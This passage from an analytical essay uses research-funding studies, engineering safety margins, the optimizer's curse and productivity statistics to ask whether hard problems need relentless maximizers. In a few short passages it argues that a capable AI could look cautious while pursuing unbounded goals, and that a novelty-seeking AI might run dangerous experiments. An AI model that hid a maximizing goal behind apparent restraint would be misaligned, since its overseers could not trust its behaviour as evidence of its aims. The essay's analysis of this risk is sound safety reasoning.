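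*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), Isenson's final report for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, also compares sources of research funding. Industry and other federal agencies spent about $7 billion on research over the same years, roughly 40% of the total, but the Defense Department had paid, directly or indirectly, for 95% of the useful knowledge. Isenson concluded that research was most likely to end up in a weapon when someone deliberately tied it to a military problem.

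In the report, a new system typically combined 100 to 300 advances, most of them minor on their own. Nearly half of the events came from work that the people involved saw as routine assignments. These people were more likely than their colleagues elsewhere to stay in the same field and with the same employer, and Isenson called them extremely conservative. This supports the view that modest, settled people can solve hard problems together.

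The same report also offers some support for Barnett and Gillen. In at least three cases, officials began developing a weapon after experts wrongly assured them that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile, and about 60% for the second Minuteman missile, occurred after development had begun. The engineers had to find new approaches as they went. In several of the most important scientific contributions, the researcher's peers had disagreed with his approach, and he had left the group and found funding elsewhere.

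### Why Hindsight found so little pure science

The study looked only at events after 1945. By its own figures, results from directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and some results from undirected research took 20 years or more. Officials settled the main technical guidelines for Polaris in 1957, so the study covered only 12 years of the history leading up to them.

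To see how much the window matters, suppose an invention depends on 100 earlier events. Fifty came from directed research and are spread evenly over the 20 years before the invention. The other fifty came from curiosity-driven research and are spread evenly from 10 to 40 years before it.

| How far back the study looks | Directed events found | Curiosity-driven events found | Share credited to curiosity |
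|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 30 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 20 years | 50 | 16.7 | 25% |
| 30 years | 50 | 33.3 | 40% |
| 40 years | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Every row covers the same history, but curiosity-driven research gets credit for a tenth of the events in a study that goes back only 12 years and half in one that goes back 40.

Hindsight's starting point had a similar effect. The teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so they left out the knowledge that both weapons relied on. The number of bits of optimization behind a choice also depends on the starting point, and Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism added no bits from Hindsight's starting point because engineers had learned them as students. Isenson accepted this, and thought that undirected research had contributed mainly by training scientists and engineers. He also thought that people who knew nothing of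 the quantum theory of solids could hardly have invented the transistor.

The study also counted every event equally, so the transistor got the same weight as a small improvement to a torpedo. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported in 1967 that scientists were still attacking the study. Federal officials doubted that it bore directly on the usefulness of basic research in general, though some wanted to apply its methods to basic science.

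### Studies that found the opposite

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), produced by the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute in 1968, covers the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, which traps reactive molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them. It follows some lines of work back to the 1850s. Its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, runs through magnetic materials in the 1930s and ends with computers in the early 1950s.

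About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal. These events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which is further back than Hindsight covered for most of its weapons. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible. TRACES has the opposite bias, because its staff stopped counting once the innovation appeared and left out later engineering. The two studies also categorize work differently. Developing a new material out of interest might count as non-mission research in TRACES, but Hindsight would have classed it as technology.

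Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, studied a larger sample in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They took ten major clinical advances, mostly in treating the heart and lungs, and identified 529 key articles that had made them possible. They judged that 62% of the articles reported basic research and 41% reported work that was not aimed at any clinical problem at the time.

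The 62% describes the kind of work and the 41% describes its purpose, though people have often quoted the two figures as if they showed the same thing. At least 21% of the articles (62 − 41) must have reported basic research by people who had a clinical problem in mind. Clinically oriented research produced 59% of the key articles, so most of them came from directed work, even though this is the study most often cited in favour of curiosity-driven research.

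Comroe and Dripps also relied on judgement to decide which articles were essential. Researchers who later tried to repeat the study concluded that its method was neither reliable nor valid. The study still has defenders. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), for example, answers a critic of animal research.

Each study's findings matched its sponsor's interests, but study design alone could have produced most of the difference between them. All three studies also looked only at successes, so they can't show how often each kind of research succeeds. Suppose 1,000 curiosity-driven projects led to 10 breakthroughs and 100 directed projects led to 5. Tracing the 15 breakthroughs back would attribute two thirds of them to curiosity-driven research, although a directed project was five times as likely to succeed. To measure success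 rates, researchers have to follow scientists from the day they receive funding.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso), a 2009 working paper published as a journal article in 2011, compares two ways of funding American biologists. Most of them depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grant funds a specified project for three to five years. Applicants must plan their experiments far ahead, and reviewers want early results before they approve a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses people rather than projects. It funds them for about five years at first, lets them change direction, and usually renews them at least once. Those it drops get two more years of money to find another source.

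HHMI told its scientists to take risks, and the economists checked whether its reviews were consistent with that advice. About 15% of the scientists lost their place at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost theirs at the second. The scientists' recent publications predicted the result of the second review but not the first, so an early failure seems to have done them little harm.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The HHMI scientists were already doing somewhat better when they were appointed, so the economists estimated each person's chance of selection, p, from factors such as earlier papers, sex and NIH funding. They gave each prizewinner a weight proportional to p ÷ (1 − p), so one with a 50% chance of selection counted about nine times as much as one with a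 10% chance. After dropping people with no close match, they compared how much each group's output had changed.

HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, with 55% more among the 5% most cited of their year and 97% more among the top 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their papers from before the appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped about 10% less with their own earlier work.

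Azoulay and colleagues plausibly read the extra failures as a sign of riskier research, but total output rose by about as much as failures did. A given paper was therefore no more likely to fail than before (1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97), and it was about 40% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.97 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.42). The estimates come from slightly different models, so these ratios are only a rough check. They suggest the scheme improved the best work more clearly than it raised the failure rate.

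The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and a gap appeared only after four or five. A comparison at the end of a three-year grant would therefore have shown little benefit from the extra freedom.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI did not choose scientists at random. Its judges may have been good at spotting those who were about to do something new, and the weighting cannot correct for what the economists could not observe. HHMI also paid generously, and its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. HHMI scientists may also have attracted better students. The economists warn that a scheme for a few dozen outstanding people might not work for everybody.

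The results, even if we accept them, do not show that scientists do better without a goal. The paper opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He got the grant and put nearly all his effort into the third project. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

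Capecchi pursued his goal with great determination, but he lacked approval for his route. An NIH grant that lists the experiments in advance resembles the rulebook that Barnett and Gillen think will fail on a hard task, while HHMI's rules let a scientist work out a new response to each obstacle. The comparison supports Barnett and Gillen on this point. It also shows that people can search this way while answering to a review committee and living on a salary.

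More recent work has returned to tracing, with far better records. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat identified past grants that the agency would probably have refused on a smaller budget. Patents on more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 cite research that those grants supported. Far fewer of the patents acknowledge NIH money directly, so the answer still depends on what counts as a link. Citing a paper also doesn't prove that the drug needed it. The study is good evidence that a large body of published research feeds into later inventions, but it does not separate open grants from directed ones.

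### A search that ignores its goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley make the stronger claim that pursuing an ambitious goal can prevent people from reaching it. Their main evidence is an experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which simulated robots had to navigate a maze.

A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The program tested a population of networks, gave each one a score, kept and slightly altered those that scored well, and discarded the rest. It repeated this many times, much as natural selection does. In the ordinary version a robot scored more the closer it ended up to the goal. In novelty search its score had nothing to do with the goal and depended only on how unusual its final position was:

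ρ(x) = (1 ÷ k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the place where the robot stopped, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots had stopped, and d is the distance between two places. The program compared each robot with the current population and with an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual when they first appeared. With k = 3, for example, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2. One that stops in a corridor where no other robot has stopped, 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 25. As more robots stop in that corridor, the score for stopping there falls, so robots have to stop somewhere new to score highly.

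In the harder of the two mazes, the most direct way toward the goal led into a dead end, and the real route began by leading away from the goal. Suppose a robot in the dead end stops 10 units from the goal, while one that has taken the first correct turn stops 40 units away. The ordinary program keeps the robot in the dead end and discards the one on the right path. It solved this maze in 3 of 40 attempts, while a program that chose its survivors at random solved it in 4 and novelty search solved it in 39.

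In an easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. The robot walked about 4 metres on average with controllers from novelty search, and about 3 with controllers selected for distance.

### How far the maze resembles science

The ordinary program failed because straight-line distance was a bad measure of progress. If Lehman and Stanley had scored the robots by distance along the correct path, every step along it would have raised a robot's score, and entering the dead end would not have. But they would have needed to know the path already. Scientists who want to cure a disease similarly often know what success looks like but have no reliable way to tell whether they are getting nearer. An unreliable measure of progress also misled the NIH reviewers who advised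 Capecchi to drop his third project.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects. A trial in the maze takes a fraction of a second of computing, and the program could run up to 250,000 of them. The maze is also small. If we describe a robot's behaviour by two coordinates and divide each into 10 steps, there are only 100 places to stop, and a search that keeps trying new ones will soon reach the goal. A project with 20 such choices has 10²⁰ possible outcomes, and almost all of them would be new and useless. Lehman and Stanley ran into a similar problem when they removed part of the maze's outer wall. The robots could then wander indefinitely into empty space, always reaching somewhere new, and novelty search rarely solved the maze.

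The researchers also helped the search by choosing what would count as new. They compared robots by where each robot stopped, which is closely related to solving a maze. If they had compared wheel movements instead, the search could have kept producing new ways of spinning on the spot. Scientists get similar help from their training, which teaches them which surprises are worth following up, and from colleagues who ignore implausible work, as Polanyi described. Some of the optimization behind a curiosity-driven discovery therefore comes from the taste that guided the scientist's curiosity.

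So curiosity is a search with its own measure of success. Novelty search ranks its robots and discards the low scorers just as the ordinary program does, and the only difference is that it scores them on novelty. The result shows that a search can solve a problem it isn't aimed at, which counts against the idea that a discovery must come from one mind pursuing a fixed, distant goal. But it gives no reason to expect a curious agent to optimize mildly. An AI that always took the most novel option would still be a maximizer, and it might run a dangerous experiment because nobody had run it before.

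Somebody also has to recognise a useful result when curiosity produces one. The computer did this in the maze by checking whether a robot had reached the goal, but in science it usually takes a person who has the problem. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering used a good example as its model of how to describe an event. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and William Guier and George Weiffenbach, two physicists at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that worked for the US Navy, began listening to its signal out of curiosity. The pitch changed as the satellite passed overhead, and within months they had found a way to calculate its whole orbit from a single pass. Their superior, Frank McClure, then saw that the method would also work in reverse, so that anyone who knew the orbit could use the signal to find their own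 position. The Navy needed to do this for its Polaris submarines.

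## How engineers settle for good enough and design with safety margins

McClure's navigation method became useful to the Navy once it could locate a submarine accurately enough to aim a missile. The Navy didn't have to wait for the most accurate method that physics allows. Most engineering also stops when the result is good enough. Engineers agree on a standard, meet it, and build in some extra strength in case they have made a mistake.

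Many engineers seem to practise mild optimization, and it works. But they might stop optimizing because they want nothing more, or because they want a great deal more and stopping is the best choice when they can't trust the numbers.

### Simon's satisficers

Traditional economics assumed a person who knows a great deal about the available options and can work out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replaced this person with one who has limited information and computing power. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs show in *Satisficing* (2022) how satisficing, Simon's alternative to maximizing, can work with several standards at once. Someone looking for a house might set a minimum floor space and a maximum price, and relax one of them if no house meets both, without having to decide how much money a square metre is worth.

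Simon's 1956 paper on satisficing describes an imaginary animal that wanders in search of food. Suppose, for illustration, that one place in 10,000 has food and the animal can inspect 97,000 places before it starves. Its chance of finding nothing is 0.9999⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00006, so a better search method would help it almost not at all. If only one place in a million has food, its chance of starving is about 91%. Satisficing works well when acceptable solutions are common, but they are not common in Barnett and Gillen's hard tasks.

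In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon treated design as a search through huge numbers of combinations. *How Engineers Think of Design*, a chapter by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, describes the procedure engineers often have in mind. The designer makes decisions one at a time while the design still meets its constraints, and goes back to try another path when it doesn't. She stops when a design is good enough or when time runs out, and takes the best one she has. With more time she might well find a better design, so we can infer little from her stopping about how good a design she wanted.

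A specification is a standard that other people can check. A customer can test whether a pump moves 200 litres a minute, but not whether it is the best possible pump. Specifications also let people work separately, because the engineer who chooses the pipes needs to know only what pressure the pump will produce. Exceeding a specification is often pointless. If a chain has ten links that each break at 10 kilonewtons (kN), doubling the strength of one link does not make the chain stronger.

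Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough, usually does worse than optimizing when people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing can do better when people cannot list what might happen, or when there are too many options to compare. Chess, for example, has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so nobody can calculate the best opening move.

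### What a factor of safety covers

The factor of safety is the usual measure of an engineer's margin:

factor of safety = load at which the part fails ÷ largest load expected in use

| Structure | Minimum factor | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner structure (US rules) | 1.5 | Unusually severe gusts and manoeuvres, variation in materials |
| Lift ropes (European standard) | 12 with three or more ropes, 16 with two | Wear from bending over pulleys, loss of a rope |
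| Metal structure of a crewed NASA spacecraft | 1.4 | Errors in predicted loads, variation in materials |
| Uncrewed American rocket (customary) | 1.25 | The same, with no crew at risk |

Lifts have large safety factors partly because heavier ropes cost little. An aircraft with a factor of 12 would be too heavy to fly, so aircraft makers rely more on testing and inspection. Lift ropes have a factor of 12 when there are three and 16 when there are two. If the ropes are equally loaded and one breaks, the factor falls to 8 in either case.

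Engineers can often use a smaller safety factor if they learn more about a structure. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center asks for a factor of 1.4 on metal parts that engineers test, but 2.6 on parts they check only by analysis.

The same safety factor can give very different protection. Suppose a part's average strength is 150, its average load is 100, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve. If each has a standard deviation of 10, the load exceeds the strength about once in 5,000 cases. If each has a standard deviation of 25, that happens about once in 13.

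Safety margins can also protect against fraud. In 1878 the engineers of the Brooklyn Bridge found that a contractor had been supplying weak wire for its cables, and much of it was already installed. Washington Roebling, the chief engineer, calculated that the bridge would still be about four times as strong as necessary, instead of at least six times. He left the bad wire in place and added about 150 wires to each cable.

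### Why the best-looking design disappoints

Engineers need safety margins more when they search harder for the best design. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. This happens even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

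Suppose a team has N designs that all fail at exactly 100 kN. It estimates each design's strength with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s = 10 kN. It picks the design with the highest estimate and allows a load equal to that estimate divided by 1.5.

| Designs compared | Average overrating of the winner | Estimated strength | True factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
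| 10 | 1.54s | 115 kN | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 125 kN | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 132 kN | 1.13 |

Picking the best of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits of selection, but here it selects only for errors that make a design look stronger. The search raises the design's estimated strength by 32% without raising its actual strength, which uses up most of the safety margin.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. With no spacing, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With a spacing of one standard deviation the average shortfall is 0.54, and with a spacing of three it is 0.07. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation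 error that a consultant later pointed out.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. If the true strengths of designs vary with standard deviation t, the adjusted estimate is:

average strength + [t² ÷ (t² + s²)] × (estimate − average strength)

With t and s both equal to 10 kN, an estimate of 132 becomes 116. If the designs are all nearly the same, t is close to zero and the adjusted estimate is close to 100. A maximizer that made this correction would still choose the design with the highest estimate, but would no longer expect too much of it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that he and his colleagues published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and that other researchers have cited it only three times.

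### Optimized structures and small flaws

In *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974), the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt described how optimization can also make a structure more sensitive to flaws. Suppose, for example, that a thin-walled tube made from a fixed amount of metal has to hold up a weight. A wider tube is harder to bend as a whole, but its wall is thinner and crumples more easily. In suitable units, a tube of radius r bends at a load of 100r² and crumples at a load of 100 ÷ r².

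At a radius of r = 0.9, the tube bends at a load of 81, before it would crumple at 123. At r = 1, it bends and crumples at the same load of 100. In theory this is the best radius, because any change lowers one of the two loads.

Thompson and Hunt warned that such designs are dangerous because the two kinds of buckling reinforce each other. A slight dent can then make the tube collapse suddenly, at a much lower load. Suppose dents reduce the strength of the r = 1 tube by 30% and that of the r = 0.9 tube by 5%. The first then holds 70 and the second about 77, so the second is stronger, although it had looked worse.

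Very small flaws can matter too. In 1945 the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter showed that, for some structures, the loss of strength grows with the square root of the flaw's size. If a flaw of 1% of the wall's thickness reduces the strength by 10%, a flaw a hundred times smaller still reduces it by 1%.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a more general version in *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999). Their main example is a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. A spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the share of sites that still have trees afterwards. With random planting, the yield starts to fall once about 60% of the sites are full, because most of the trees are then connected. Planting each tree where it adds most to the expected yield can raise the yield above 90%. The resulting forest has many firebreaks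 where sparks are common and few where they are rare.

A simplified calculation shows a drawback of this design. Two areas have 90 trees each, and 90% of sparks land in the first. The forester can divide the trees into 12 separate plots.

| Plots in each area | Average trees lost if sparks fall as expected | Average trees lost if the pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 (best for the expected pattern) | 12 | 28 |
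| 6 and 6 | 15 | 15 |

The optimized forest does slightly better if the forester is right about the sparks, and much worse if he is wrong. A tree growing in a firebreak would also let a fire spread to the next plot. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often handle such risks by settling for less than the peak yield. They emphasize that the model isn't meant to represent any real system. Real forests, for example, have firefighters.

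Designers can also include fragility among the things they minimize. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) minimize the cost of material and the sensitivity to flaws together in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*. However, some of the conflict between robustness and performance may be unavoidable. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) find in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* that certain simple networks cannot maximize both.

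### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

In the early 20th century, engineers learned that the weight of a long suspension bridge helps hold its deck steady, and they concluded that the deck needed less stiffening than earlier engineers had given it. Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on this theory, applied it to a bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State. The state's engineers had planned trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff proposed solid girders 8 feet deep, which helped cut the estimated cost from about $11 million to about $8 million.

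| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of stiffening | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 350 |

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell in moderate winds even before the bridge opened in July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, it began to twist, and within hours the main span fell into the water. The designers had allowed for a steady sideways wind of more than twice that speed. But as the deck twisted, the wind pushed on it in a way that increased the next twist, until the deck tore apart. A larger factor of safety against steady wind would not necessarily have prevented the collapse.

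Deep trusses had kept earlier bridges from twisting, a benefit engineers did not calculate. Moisseiff removed this protection when he optimized the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for cost and steady loads. The successful bridges that had made the old margins seem excessive were heavier, wider or stiffer, so they were little evidence that such a light, narrow deck would be safe. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the 19th century. The replacement for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in 1950, had trusses 33 feet deep, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel.

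Moisseiff was a respected engineer and did not act recklessly. He had good reason to think that the uncertainty had shrunk, so he gave up what looked like excess safety margin to design a cheaper and more slender bridge.

### Rockets and racing cars

In some fields, designers run close to the limit on purpose. A rocket that went into orbit in a single stage would need to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, counting losses on the way up. If its exhaust leaves at 3.5 kilometres per second, the share of its launch mass that reaches orbit is:

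e^(−9.4 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 0.068

If the tanks and engines take up 5.5% of the launch mass, 1.3% is left for cargo. Making them 20% heavier would leave only 0.2%. Real rockets drop empty stages on the way up, which eases the problem, but they still cannot have safety margins as large as a lift's.

In the mid-1980s, Formula One teams built special engines for qualifying, the short session that decides starting positions. These engines produced over 1,000 horsepower and lasted only a few laps. After the sport's governing body required teams to use the same engine for more than one race, teams built engines that lasted. Yacht designers have sometimes left too little safety margin. In 1995 the racing yacht *oneAustralia* broke in two and sank during the America's Cup challenger races, though its whole crew survived.

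These engineers have much the same training as people who design lifts. Their margins are thinner because extra weight is a bigger problem for them and, in the case of an engine, failure is less serious. This counts against the idea that engineers are simply cautious people.

### Whether margins come from mild motives

A maximizer can look exactly like a satisficer when searching is expensive. Suppose each new design has a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and trying one costs c, in the same units. If the best design so far has quality z, another try beats it with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z) ÷ 2 on average. The maximizer should therefore stop when:

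(1 − z)² ÷ 2 ≤ c

With c = 0.02, she accepts the first design of at least 0.8, after about 5 tries on average. Anyone watching would say she had a standard and settled for it. With c = 0.00005, she accepts only a design of at least 0.99, which takes about 100 tries. A person who wanted only 0.8 would keep that standard when searching became easier, and save time.

We should therefore be able to tell why an engineer chose a margin by what she does when uncertainty or cost falls. An engineer with modest aims would keep the old margin, while one pushing as hard as she dared would cut it and use what she saved to improve performance. Moisseiff's bridge fits the second description, as does Goddard's lower safety factor for tested parts.

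Aircraft wings are a more mixed case, because manufacturers cut weight as far as a fixed safety margin allows. American regulators have kept the required safety factor at 1.5 since before the Second World War, although engineers can now predict loads and stresses far better. When Boeing tested a 777 wing to destruction in 1995, it broke at 1.54 times the largest expected load. An Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 1.5 times in 2006, and Airbus reinforced the design. An AI could design wings in the same way if people set the factor and could test the result, although this would not help with a requirement that nobody had thought to write down.

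Even a maximizer may still need margins when its predictions improve. Suppose new software halves the error in a team's estimates and also lets the team compare 1,000 designs instead of 10. The average amount by which the team overrates the winning design rises slightly, from 1.54s to 3.24 × 0.5s = 1.62s, where s is the original standard deviation of the error. A capable AI that searched very widely would therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, and its margins would not be evidence that it had modest aims.

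That kind of care protects the goal, and protects other people only when their safety is part of it. A dam owner who had to pay for flood damage would build a strong dam whether or not he cared about the people downstream. An indifferent owner who did not have to pay would make it only strong enough to protect his own investment, just as indifferent bomb designers would still have checked whether their bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Human engineers often care about the people who use what they build, but we cannot tell how much from margins that also serve their employers.

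## How much science depends on a few exceptional researchers

The hopeful reading of the historical record relies heavily on typical engineers, who stop once their work meets a standard. But if a small number of unusual people make most important discoveries, the typical scientist may be the wrong one to study. Isenson's report on American weapons research described settled employees doing routine assignments, whereas Yudkowsky's example in 2021 was von Neumann.

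### Lotka's law

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Lotka (1926) set out to determine "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress" of science. He used two lists. One was of chemists in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916 and the other was of physicists in a chronological history of physics, according to Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. The number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one:

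authors with n papers ≈ authors with one paper ÷ n²

For every 1,000 chemists who wrote one paper, about 250 wrote two, 111 wrote three and 10 wrote ten. Across the whole series, single-paper authors make up 6 ÷ π² ≈ 61% of all authors, and those with ten or more papers make up about 6%.

This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of researchers who write at least ten produce about 45% of all papers. If the limit is 1,000, they produce about 62%.

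The rule fits Lotka's own lists well, since about 60% of his authors made one contribution. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) generalizes it by replacing 1/n² with 1/nᵃ, where a is often nearly 2. The distribution is very sensitive to a. At a = 2.5, about 75% of authors would write one paper and fewer than 2% would write ten or more.

The law leaves out people who publish nothing. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) discusses data from large laboratories where more than a third of the professional staff published no papers in four years. A ten-year list also exaggerates some differences, because a chemist who retired in 1908 may appear in it once after a long and productive career. The list counts a minor note the same as a great discovery.

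### Shockley's eight factors

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, found in laboratory data that some people produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others (*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, 1957). People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or speak.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities and output depends on their product. He listed eight: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing well enough, learning from criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and persisting with revisions. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would be 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as productive. If the abilities added instead of multiplying, she would be only 50% more productive.

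To see how this affects a whole profession, suppose that at each of the eight abilities, a scientist is equally likely to be 1.5 times as good as a typical colleague or two-thirds as good, and that the abilities are independent.

| Abilities above the typical level | Share of scientists | Output (typical = 1) | Share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 3.5% | 11 to 26 | 24% |
| 6 | 11% | 5.1 | 29% |
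| 5 | 22% | 2.3 | 26% |
| 4 | 27% | 1 | 14% |
| 3 or fewer | 36% | 0.44 or less | 6% |

The top seventh of these scientists produce more than half of the output, although none of them is extreme in any single quality. They are good at most things and have few weaknesses.

Three of Shockley's eight abilities (working on the problem, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions) are close to what people mean by drive. A scientist who was 50% better than a typical colleague at all eight would produce about 26 times as much, while one who was 50% better at only the other five would produce 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as much. On these numbers, drive is valuable, but someone without unusual drive could still be exceptional.

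Shockley offered his list of eight abilities as a plausible explanation and did not measure them. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* notes that he tried to take sole credit for the transistor, which he had invented with two colleagues, and later promoted eugenics. It traces those later views back to Shockley's own paper, which is a reason to be careful with his assumption that the differences lie in the people themselves.

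A similar distribution could arise among scientists of equal ability if success brought the jobs, students and grants that make further success easier. Suppose a scientist with one paper has a 1/2 chance of writing another, one with two has a 2/3 chance, one with three has a 3/4 chance, and so on. Half of these scientists would stop at one paper, a sixth would stop at two, and 10% would write ten or more. The share who write exactly n papers is 1 ÷ [n(n + 1)], which falls off almost exactly as Lotka's law does when n is large. Publication counts alone therefore can't show whether the most productive scientists are abler, more driven or better placed.

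### Separating luck from the scientist

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tracked the papers of 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received within ten years of publication.

A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists wrote their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first paper because that was when they published most. Shuffling the citation counts among each physicist's papers did not change this pattern.

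To test whether this was pure luck, the researchers used a model in which everyone draws papers from the same pool and scientists differ only in how many they write. The model reproduced the random timing but incorrectly predicted how the impact of a scientist's best paper rises with the number of papers she writes. It also could not explain why the most-cited papers came from people whose other papers were well cited.

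They then gave each scientist a personal factor, Q, that stays the same throughout her career:

impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which varies randomly from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. In this model, differences among one person's papers therefore come from luck, and lasting differences between people come from Q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two variances can be compared directly. The researchers estimated a variance of 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, with no correlation between the two.

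For a single paper, Q accounts for only 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.93) ≈ 18% of the variation. But luck averages out over a career. Its variance in the average of 20 papers is only 0.93 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.05, so Q accounts for about 82%. This makes it fairly easy to identify good physicists from 20 papers, even though it is hard to predict whether their next paper will matter.

For a scientist with many papers, the estimate of Q is:

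Q = e^(average of ln c − 0.92)

where c is the number of citations to each paper. If the papers typically got 10 citations, Q would be about 4. One huge success has little effect, since multiplying the citations of one paper in 20 by ten raises Q by only 12%. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately for the first and second halves of each career. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce.

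Writing more papers helps scientists with a high Q much more than others. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one of them to get 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect her best paper to get 250. Doubling the number of papers would add about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. If drive only made people write more, it would do little for most scientists.

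The same estimates allow a rough calculation of how many ordinary scientists could replace an exceptional one. If a scientist of average Q writes a paper at a certain high level of success once in every 740 attempts, a scientist whose Q is two standard deviations above average would write one about once in every 50. About 15 average scientists could then produce as many of these papers as she does, if each wrote as many papers overall. This calculation doesn't cover discoveries that depend on one person holding all the parts in mind together.

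Nobody knows what causes Q. Sinatra and colleagues could not establish how far it depends on a scientist's education, institution, gender or field, and they point out that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected these factors. Citations also depend partly on reputation, so Q may partly reflect fame. The main sample included only physicists who had spent at least 20 years in research, which leaves out those who quit early, but the results held in six other disciplines and under looser selection rules.

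### What collaborators lose when a star dies

If exceptional scientists matter because of their ideas, their colleagues should do worse without them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, working paper 2008, published 2010) tested this by studying what happened when a star died suddenly. Comparing scientists who work with stars to those who don't would be misleading, because stars choose good collaborators.

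The economists started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, whom they identified by large grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 112 died suddenly at 67 or younger between 1979 and 2003, while still active in research. On average, these 112 had published 139 papers and had 47 collaborators on the faculty of American medical schools.

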